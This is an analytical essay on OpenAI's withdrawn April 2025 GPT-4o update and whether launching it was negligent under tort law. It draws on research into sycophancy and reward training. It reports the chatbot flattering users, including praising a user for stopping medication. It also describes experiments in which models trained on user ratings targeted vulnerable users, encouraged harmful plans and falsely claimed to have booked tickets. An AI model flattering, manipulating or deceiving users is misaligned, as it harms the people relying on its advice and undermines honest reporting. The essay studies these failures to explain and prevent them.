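# The April 2025 GPT-4o Sycophancy Update and the Question of Developer Negligence

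## What happened and what negligence means

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users quickly began to complain. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to return to its late March version, which, according to the same investigation, was among the updates Altman called too "sycophant-y". OpenAI published a brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. According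 to the first, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, though how far they concern this update is a separate question.

In its second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described its decision to launch as "the wrong call". That leaves open whether the decision was negligent, because the outcome of a decision doesn't establish how carefully it was made. To judge negligence, we need an account of what due care required and what OpenAI knew, or could have found out, at the time of the launch.

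### Sycophancy, training and testing

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In the best-known example from April 2025, a Reddit user reported telling ChatGPT about a decision to stop taking medication. Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, quotes the chatbot's reply as "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes the same words. The exchange is known only from the user's account, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. The quoted reply still illustrates sycophancy because it praises the user's decision without addressing the drug, the illness or a doctor's advice, all of which affect whether stopping is wise.

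Flattery is the most visible form of sycophancy, but there are others. OpenAI wrote that the April update also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A sycophantic answer can therefore be gloomy or hostile if it follows the user's lead. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, supplies a rough test, reproduced in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). When a user asks a factual question, the facts in the answer should stay the same whatever opinion the user expresses with it.

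The tendency comes from how developers make assistants. A language model starts out as a predictor of text, and post-training turns it into something that answers questions. OpenAI describes two stages of post-training. Engineers first train the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and the training process scores them and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

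A reward signal is a source of those scores. OpenAI uses several at once and gives each a weight. They measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. Training strengthens whatever raises the weighted total. If one signal favours agreeable answers and the others don't outweigh it, the model becomes more agreeable, even though nobody at the company wanted that.

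Before a release, OpenAI also runs A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version while others keep the old one. The company then compares users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product. These tests measure reactions well but are much weaker at measuring whether an answer helped the user, because someone who has just received bad advice in a warm tone may rate it highly and never report what followed. Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared prompts without live users, can catch such failures if someone has written prompts that would expose them.

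### Negligence in law

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would take against a foreseeable risk to others. A person or firm can be negligent without meaning to harm anyone. In the United States, negligence is mostly a matter of state law, which judges have built up case by case, and the main elements are similar from state to state. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) lists four things that a plaintiff must prove: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the plaintiff suffered damage, and the breach caused the damage. Some accounts, such as the entry in the legal reference service vLex, count five because they split causation in two.

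Duty is often the easiest element to establish. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law quoted by the law firm Whitfield Law, says that an actor ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care when its conduct creates a risk of physical harm, although courts may limit the duty in exceptional classes of cases. Breach is conduct that falls short of the care owed. Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) divides causation into two parts. The injury must be one that would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them must be direct enough to justify holding the defendant legally responsible, which typically excludes injuries that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. Courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims when the damage is purely economic than when it involves personal injury or damaged property.

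Any element of negligence can fail even when the others are met. A company that carelessly releases a chatbot might owe nothing to a user whom it only embarrassed. It might also escape liability for a careless release if the injured person was using a different version. However, an employer can be liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, so a plaintiff need not show that the chief executive was personally careless.

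American law also recognizes strict products liability, under which a person injured by a defective product can recover from its commercial seller without proving negligence, according to the Congressional Research Service. A finding that ChatGPT was defective would therefore not establish that OpenAI had been careless, and OpenAI could still be liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

The dispute over the April update is mainly about breach, and the usual starting point for breach is *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour, with a string of other barges moored outside her. A tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster adjusted her lines inadequately. The barges broke adrift, a tanker's propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*,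 and she sank. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but the bargee, the man in charge of her, had left the evening before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The court had to decide whether his absence was a failure of care by the barge's owner.

Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Care is lacking when the defendant leaves out a precaution for which

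B < P × L.

The bargee had been gone for twenty-one hours without excuse, in a crowded wartime harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges. The court therefore found the owner at fault and made it bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Hand offered the algebra only as something that might bring the idea "into relief", and most of his reasoning is about circumstances. A storm or a busy harbour raises P. The burden includes more than wages, since a man who lives on a barge must be able to go ashore. The court limited its holding to daylight working hours and left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. So the formula tests one untaken precaution at a time, under the conditions of the day. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the fair comparison is between the burden of a precaution and the expected harm it would have prevented. Kamin and Rachlinski report that the formula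 is now the standard most often cited in legal discussions of negligence. It does not supply the numbers, and for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, even a tiny P for each conversation can matter.

### Moral negligence, recklessness and reasonable error

Moral negligence has the same core as legal negligence but doesn't require the conditions for a lawsuit, such as an injury. An agent is morally negligent when it fails to notice a risk to others, or to give it proper weight, despite having the ability and opportunity to do so. A driver who reads messages at the wheel is negligent even if they get home without hurting anyone and owe no damages.

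Blaming people for something that did not occur to them has long been hard to justify. Open Casebook, an online collection of law teaching materials, raises this problem about negligent homicide, where punishing people for what they should have known risks injustice. It also notes that many jurisdictions require a higher degree of negligence for crimes than for civil liability. One reply traces the ignorance to an earlier choice, such as a decision not to run a test or not to ask the person who would have known. This reply suits companies better than individuals, because a firm decides in advance which risks it will measure and whose objections can stop a launch, and its ignorance often results from those decisions. The case for blame is much weaker if no such choice led to the ignorance.

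Knowledge within a company is also spread among many people, so a tester may have seen something that the executive approving a launch has not. It seems right to treat the company as knowing whatever its staff told it through its reporting channels, because collecting and weighing such reports is part of taking care.

Recklessness is going ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a reckless person "consciously disregards" a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person should be aware of one but is not. Civil law uses a similar idea. Rapp observes in *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, a law review article, that the Restatement refers to conscious disregard of a substantial risk of serious harm, but that courts have been unable to interpret the key elements of that definition consistently. In a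 California case quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained*, a page on the state's jury instructions, the court thought a jury could see a facility's knowing violation of staffing rules as qualitatively different from simple negligence when it was part of a practice of cutting costs that put elderly and dependent patients in danger.

Awareness comes in degrees, and the middle cases are hard to classify. Suppose a manager sees a danger, has misgivings, and then talks himself into believing it is tiny. On one view he is only negligent, because he no longer believes in the danger when he acts. If he deliberately avoided investigating it, it is more natural to call him reckless. A charge of recklessness also requires knowing that a product might seriously hurt someone, not just that it feels wrong in some way.

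A reasonable error is a decision that turned out badly even though the person who made it took due care with the information available. Whether an error is reasonable or negligent depends on the quality of the decision, not on how much harm resulted. OpenAI's phrase "the wrong call" could describe either kind. For example, it fits a doctor who reasonably prescribes the recommended drug to a patient with an allergy that no examination would have revealed, but it also fits a doctor who negligently prescribes it without opening the patient's file.

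### Three verdicts, two questions

Commentators on the April update tend to conclude that OpenAI was negligent, that it made a reasonable error, or that it behaved well in correcting itself. The first two verdicts are about the decision to launch, and at most one of them can be true. The third is about what OpenAI did once it knew something was wrong, and it is compatible with either of the first two. Recklessness would be a more serious finding than negligence about the decision to launch.

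Whether OpenAI was negligent in releasing the update is a separate question from how well it responded afterwards. A driver who hits a cyclist while looking at his phone may then stop, call an ambulance and tell the police the truth. He deserves credit for that, but he was still negligent at the wheel. Another driver might be blameless in the collision and then leave the scene. In the same way, a rollback within days is poor evidence that OpenAI had tested the update properly, and poor testing would not show that the rollback came too late or did too little. The two questions are easy to confuse because a frank apology affects how people see everything that came before it.

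The two questions also start at different times. When OpenAI approved the launch, it had its test results and its testers' opinions. By the evening of 27 April it also had two days of public complaints, and it knew more with each later decision, including what to replace the update with and what to tell users. One can fairly expect more care as a developer learns more, so an omission that was excusable on 24 April might not have been excusable in June.

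### Judging without hindsight

A court must judge breach by what the defendant knew or should have known before the injury, and must ignore what the accident revealed. The "should have known" standard prevents a defendant from benefiting from its own failure to look. If an easy and obvious test would have exposed a danger, the danger was knowable, whether or not anyone ran the test. Later events can still be evidence of what such a test would have found, but they cannot show by themselves that anyone had reason to run it.

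Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once one knows that it happened, can make a reasonable error look negligent. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told each of four groups that a different outcome had occurred, told a fifth group nothing, and asked all of them how likely each outcome had been at the start. On average, members of each informed group rated the outcome they had been given as the likeliest, despite an instruction to disregard it. The law article *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias, the readiness to assume that people who cause accidents have been careless, which can also make a reasonable error look negligent.

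Kamin and Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of care. They played three versions of a half-hour tape with slides to 76 Stanford undergraduates. In the foresight version, a city planning committee was deciding whether to employ an operator for a new drawbridge through the winter, when no ships passed, so that someone could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. In the hindsight version, the city had decided against it, a barge and ice had lodged under the bridge, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The third version was the same trial, but the judge also warned participants about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently.

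The evidence was practically identical throughout. Six witnesses testified, including a meteorologist who said that the river had reached dangerous levels 14 times in 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so under Hand's formula the precaution was worth taking if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10 per cent.

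Among those who judged in foresight, 24 per cent (6 of 25) would have hired the operator. Of the participants who knew about the flood, 56.9 per cent (29 of 51) found that the city should have hired one. Most of this second group therefore found the city negligent for a choice that three quarters of the foresight group had made. The second group also gave higher estimates of the probability of a flood. The judge's warning made almost no difference. Of those who heard it, 56.0 per cent held the city liable, compared with 57.7 per cent of those who did not.

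The experiment was small, and Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that it differed from a real trial. The participants were students who decided alone, without jury deliberation or instruction on the burden of proof, which may have enlarged the gap. A trial also encourages people to assign blame more than a planning meeting does. Still, the basic effect is well supported, as earlier studies had found it in physicians, surgeons and voters. Other research suggests that it grows with the severity of the outcome, so particular care is needed where deaths followed.

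Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that the warning failed because nobody had to act on it, whereas in the studies that did reduce the bias, people had to write down reasons why things might have turned out otherwise. For the April update, that means reconstructing the information OpenAI had on 24 April and asking what else might plausibly have followed, including that users might have found the model a little gushing and soon forgotten about it. The same caution applies to OpenAI's own account, because OpenAI already knew the outcome when it wrote on 2 May that, "looking back", its testers' doubts had been "hinting at something important".

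Kamin and Rachlinski allow, however, that the foresight group might be the one in error, since people may underrate dangers that have not yet materialised. A team about to ship a product that its trial users like is badly placed to imagine the harm the product could do, and a duty of care exists partly to correct the habit of thinking that nothing will go wrong.

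## What was known about flattery before April 2025

By 24 April 2025 OpenAI knew a good deal about the kind of harm a flattering chatbot could do. It had some evidence about how serious that harm could be, much of it from work on other problems, and very little about how likely a particular update was to go wrong. Hand's formula weighs likelihood and severity, but a company has to have a kind of harm in mind before it can think of a precaution against it.

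### Replika and the first warnings, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI's staff argued about emotionally vulnerable users two years before ChatGPT was released. In 2020, OpenAI's language model powered Replika, an app in which people created chatbot friends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that many users fell in love with these companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI policy researcher, tested the company's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes responded with disturbing, detailed guidance. In memos and on Slack, some employees called Replika's use of the technology risky, while others said that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually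 stopped working together.

Krueger later said in an interview that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her tests and the memos support her claim about the kind of harm and its severity, since bad guidance about suicide can kill. They provide much less evidence about its likelihood, and the debate was about dependence and dangerous advice in another company's product, not about flattery. Krueger also gave the interview for an article about harm that had already happened, so her claim that harm was foreseen deserves more caution than the tests she ran at the time.

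The word "sycophant" entered the discussion in 2021, when the researcher Ajeya Cotra published *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* as a guest post on the blog Cold Takes. She imagined an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good, and may well hire someone who does whatever pleases the child in the short term. Cotra argued that people who train a powerful model by rating its behaviour are in a similar position. They will sometimes approve of bad behaviour because it looks good, and training may then produce a model whose goal is to win approval.

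Cotra thus described the mechanism behind the April update almost four years in advance. But she was writing about far more powerful systems, with examples such as a model that secretly releases pathogens so that it can quickly develop the cures. She said that the unintended goals researchers had seen weren't dangerous, and that experts disagreed widely about the risk. A product manager who read her post in 2025 could have learned what kind of failure to look for, but not how often a chatbot would fail that way or how those failures would affect users.

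Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, had a test for sycophancy by the end of 2022. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) describes the test, in which simulated users reveal a view when they introduce themselves, for instance on politics or philosophy, and then ask a multiple-choice question on the subject. A model is sycophantic if its answers follow the user's view. Georgetown Law lists Anthropic's question set among the public resources that any developer could use.

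Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, gave the same tasks to Google's PaLM models. Larger models were more sycophantic, and so were models given extra training to follow instructions. When a user endorsed a false sum, the models even agreed with it, though they could otherwise recognize it as false. To reduce sycophancy, Wei and colleagues proposed further training on simple examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer. By August 2023, developers could therefore find a public test and an easy partial fix. Both dealt with opinions and facts, however, so a model that did well on the test could still congratulate someone for giving up medication.

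### Why raters reward agreement

Perez and colleagues had used artificial prompts, which left open whether commercial chatbots behaved the same way and whether human ratings caused it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined both questions in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The assistants praised a poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user merely wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 was the least affected of the five when a user suggested a wrong answer, but it was still sycophantic.

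To find out what raters reward, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the answer they preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature counted:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

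Here φ is +1, 0 or −1, depending on how answer A compares with answer B on a feature, α is that feature's weight, and σ turns the total into a probability. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 per cent. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

Small preferences can still matter once a company trains on them. Anthropic trained Claude 2 using a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will rate highly. Sharma and colleagues used it to score answers to users who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still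 scored higher in 45 per cent of cases.

Optimizing answers against these scores had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but picking the highest-scoring of several candidate answers reduced others. The study showed that ratings create some pressure towards agreement and that OpenAI's models already tended to agree with users, but not how far a given training run would push them. Errors about poems and trivia are also weak evidence of how severe the problem could become. OpenAI gave the researchers free access to its models, though this doesn't prove that anyone at the company read the results. Still, a team planning to train on users' ratings could have found the paper with an ordinary literature search.

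### The experiment on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

In November 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues published the closest precedent for the April update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They asked what would happen if a developer trained a model on ratings from its users instead of from paid raters. They expected developers to find this attractive because the data are free and satisfied users come back.

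Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. In each round, the model held a batch of conversations with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave its answers the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the well-rated answers more likely and the badly rated ones less likely. The researchers repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising. They drew on about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings: talking through a personal problem with a chatbot therapist, booking a ticket, deciding whether to try something harmful, and discussing politics.

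At first every simulated user gave ratings that the model could exploit. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The therapist chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence. When the booking software failed, the model told users it had booked their ticket. It left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and strongly agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme.

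Not all real users are so easy to exploit, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Users whose background notes described them as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot rewarded it for validating them, while those described as independent did not. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from such cues and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the most reward because it pleased both groups.

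For a company that relies on A/B tests, this is the most important result in the paper. A model that harms 2 per cent of its users and serves the others well can get excellent average ratings, and the harmed users may be among those who rate it highly. Williams and colleagues chose the 2 per cent figure for the experiment rather than measuring it in a population. But at ChatGPT's size, even one weekly user in a thousand is half a million people. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, just one vulnerable group, could make up 5 to 15 per cent of the population.

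The safeguards tested had mixed results. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up to three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of travelling. Existing tests often missed the problem. The manipulative models frequently scored no worse than the original on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, and their scores did not differ from the original's when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. A language model used to check the training conversations did flag the blatant cases in therapy and politics.

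No real people took part in the experiment, and Williams and colleagues admit that the setting about harmful choices was unrealistic. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters. Their training rewarded user approval almost exclusively, whereas the April update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to several other reward signals. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the kind of harm and its possible severity, but weaker evidence about how likely that harm was at OpenAI. Williams and colleagues opposed training on user feedback, writing that "we hope our work provides evidence against its usage".

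### What OpenAI had measured and written down

At least some people at OpenAI knew of this paper before the release. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in early April 2025, cites it in the introduction as evidence that a chatbot may use sycophancy to raise its ratings. The citation doesn't show that the people who designed or approved the April update had read the earlier paper, but it makes it hard to argue that OpenAI was unaware of the danger.

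OpenAI began the study after a new voice feature, announced in May 2024, raised worries about emotional attachment. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people who tested the feature before its release told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when they finished. In November 2024 the researchers collected 4,076 survey responses from users of the voice feature, some of them very heavy users. They also ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. In a separate trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days with different model versions and instructions.

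The heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence and socialized less. Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, while a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. The researchers assigned participants to versions of the chatbot but did not control how much each person used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. They also did not test flattery. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the ChatGPT team treated the rate at which users returned each day or week as an important measure of success. Despite its limits, the company's own research had just given it a reason to doubt that measure by linking very heavy use with worse outcomes.

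On 2 May, OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it said had not been a primary focus. In the study, OpenAI had already asked thousands of users about this sort of use, and both heavy and ordinary users acknowledged that ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations. OpenAI therefore knew that people used ChatGPT this way, though it may well have underestimated how common it was.

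OpenAI had a rule against flattery when it released the update. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, dates the first Model Spec to May 2024, with revisions in February and April 2025. The version in force at the release was OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of 11 April. Its section "Don't be sycophantic" says that the assistant's purpose is to help users, not to "flatter" them or constantly agree with them. A user who asks for criticism should get constructive feedback from a "firm sounding board", not from "a sponge that doles out praise". The Spec also forbids white lies, such as assuring a man who has cheated on his girlfriend that she will forgive him if he is truly sorry.

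The rule proves that OpenAI had recognized the kind of failure that occurred two weeks later. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI knew how severe the harm could be. The rule's stated reason is that sycophancy "erodes trust", and its examples are a definition of the electoral college, a haiku about a McDonald's meal and a question about which president the assistant prefers. Someone who had read only this rule might have expected a flattering model to be irritating and unreliable, without thinking of psychosis or suicide.

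OpenAI had also started to test models against its rules. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published on 12 February, announced that OpenAI had begun gathering difficult prompts to check adherence to each principle in the Spec, and that it was releasing them publicly. Yet on 2 May OpenAI wrote that it had no deployment evaluations specifically for sycophancy. Both statements can be true if OpenAI used the February prompts to track progress but did not make them a condition of release. In that case, it already had a starting point for a sycophancy test but did not use it when deciding whether to launch.

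The most direct warning came from users in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to several lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails put the matter "on our radar" as "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

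These emails gave senior executives notice that ordinary conversations were having strange effects on some people. They concerned earlier versions of the model, and the senders described wonderful experiences rather than injuries, so a reader could have taken them for eccentric fan mail. A few emails also can't establish how common the problem was, but OpenAI could have looked into that. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. Classifiers already built for the MIT study could screen millions of conversations for signs such as emotional dependence without anyone reading them. Each classifier was essentially a written question put to a language model, so one that looked for grandiose beliefs, or for a chatbot endorsing them, would probably have cost little to try.

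### Could general warnings predict this update?

OpenAI's defenders can reply that none of this predicted that the April update would fail. By OpenAI's count, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The warnings about sycophancy applied to all of them, so they gave no reason to stop one in particular. Sharma and colleagues' mixed results support this reply, since stronger optimization for human preferences reduced some kinds of sycophancy.

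Later research has also made it less clear how much human ratings contribute to sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages in the training of open models and found that much of it was present before preference training, which often added little or nothing. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that people preferred somewhat more validating answers on average, but often in cases where agreement was appropriate. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models deferred to claims in a prompt even before post-training, but that dropping a correct answer when a user objected was largely absent before post-training and present in every post-trained model examined. These papers weren't available to OpenAI in April 2025 and don't examine ChatGPT's thumbs-up data,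 but they suggest that a careful reader at the time could reasonably have been unsure how much sycophancy any one training run would add.

The reply is persuasive about likelihood, but it only partly excuses OpenAI. Due care requires a developer to take precautions in proportion to the risk, whether or not it can predict that a release will fail. The precaution at issue was a test, which is meant to reveal what nobody can predict. The research was also more specific than the reply implies. Williams and colleagues had studied training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and the April update introduced a reward signal of that type. That was a reason to examine this release more closely than one that only improved the model's coding.

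A better defence is that the available tests might not have worked, since Williams and colleagues found that standard sycophancy tests often missed manipulative models. But those tests were least sensitive when a model behaved badly with only a few users, and the April model's flattery was so obvious that users noticed it within hours or days. Even a small set of prompts about bad business ideas, grandiose beliefs and stopping medication would have had a fair chance of catching it. OpenAI also admits that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was already developing sycophancy evaluations.

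Recklessness is much harder to establish from what OpenAI knew before the update. The evidence of grave harm came mostly from the Replika debate and from simulations, while the rule against sycophancy described it as a problem for trust and honest feedback. Someone at OpenAI may have concluded from these that a more flattering ChatGPT could seriously injure people, but neither OpenAI's postmortem nor the New York Times investigation identifies anyone who did before the launch.

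## How the update was trained and why it flattered users

OpenAI says that several training changes that each looked like an improvement together weakened the part of the process that had kept sycophancy down. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen, and later experiments support parts of the explanation, but OpenAI has not shown that this is what happened in April 2025.

### The recipe and the April changes

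OpenAI wrote on 2 May that each update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT involves new post-training. The first stage, fine-tuning on ideal answers, teaches the model by imitation, so it leads to flattery mainly if the example answers are flattering. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen kinds of answers that no engineer intended, if they score well.

OpenAI says it often tests many small changes to the training process separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model for launch. The candidate changes in April included better use of user feedback, better use of memory and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI said this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed that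 the changes together had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check", but did not say what that primary signal measures.

A new reward signal can reduce an existing signal's influence by outweighing it, even if the existing signal is unchanged. New data could have a similar effect without changing any signal's weight, for instance if the primary signal scores candid and flattering responses to the added prompts almost equally.

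### An invented example with two signals

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan and the model can give one of two answers. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on a signal that predicts thumbs-up ratings. The flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

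Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.8 − 0.5w

Flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer wins when 0.5 + 0.4w exceeds 0.8 − 0.5w, that is, when w is greater than one third. Suppose w starts at zero and engineers are considering two changes, each of which would add 0.2 to w.

| Version | w | Candid | Flattering | Candid answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
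| Either change alone | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Both changes | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 | −0.06 |

An engineer who tests each change separately and checks only which answer wins will approve both, and the combined model will flatter users. But either change alone cuts the candid answer's lead over the flattering one by more than half, so an engineer who measured the lead would have had a warning before combining them. Separate tests can therefore miss this kind of failure because they never try the combination, or because they record only whether a change has caused a visible problem.

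Real training uses more signals than the example, and the scores vary by prompt. It also changes how often a model gives each kind of answer, rather than selecting only the highest-scoring one.

### How optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They assume that training raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. The ideal result is then

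π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y))

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, π is the probability after training, r is the reward, and β measures how strongly the reward changes the probabilities. Each answer becomes more or less common depending on its reward.

In the invented example, if β is 10 and the starting model gives candid and flattering answers equally often, training on the primary signal alone leaves flattery in about 5 per cent of answers. Either change alone raises that to 23 per cent, and both together raise it to 65 per cent. The shift from mostly candid to mostly flattering answers is therefore steep but continuous.

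Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement with a user's false belief exactly when, among the starting model's answers, those that agree have a higher average value of e^(βr) than those that correct the user. Here r is the reward and β is how strongly training optimizes for it. When β is small, comparing the average rewards is enough. The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree. If the model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has little to amplify. This fits recent findings that much sycophancy exists before preference training. The April changes could therefore have increased the tendency without creating it.

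The same paper traces a biased reward back to the people who rate answers. Under the standard method of learning a reward from comparisons, agreement gets a higher average reward if raters prefer it on average, measured in log-odds. Counting votes can mislead, because raters might choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons but reject a few agreeing answers so strongly that the learned reward favours correction. So a developer can't reliably tell from a glance at the ratings which way training will push, but can find out by measuring the rewards.

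Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then had a model write several candidate answers and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that optimization increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

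The proofs assume unlimited data and exact optimization, and the experiments used neither ChatGPT's ratings nor OpenAI's reward signals. This research therefore establishes that the mechanism is real and common, but not how strong it is in a particular commercial model.

### Why thumbs ratings are a risky signal

ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are judging answers to their own questions, whereas hired raters usually judge answers to someone else's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from people judging answers to their own questions produces more sycophancy, because people with a mistaken belief tend to reward answers that share it. They did not test this, though thumbs data closely match the kind of feedback they describe.

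*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study by researchers at Meta, offers some indirect support. It measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. When the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. It was only 3.4 points in a dataset whose paid raters imagined that they had written the request, and −2.3 points in one that sampled raters from five countries to study differing values. In Chatbot Arena, the overall margin also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. The comparison suggests that the source of the ratings matters a great deal, but it can't isolate the effect of rating one's own conversation, because the datasets differ in many other ways, including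 the questions and the models.

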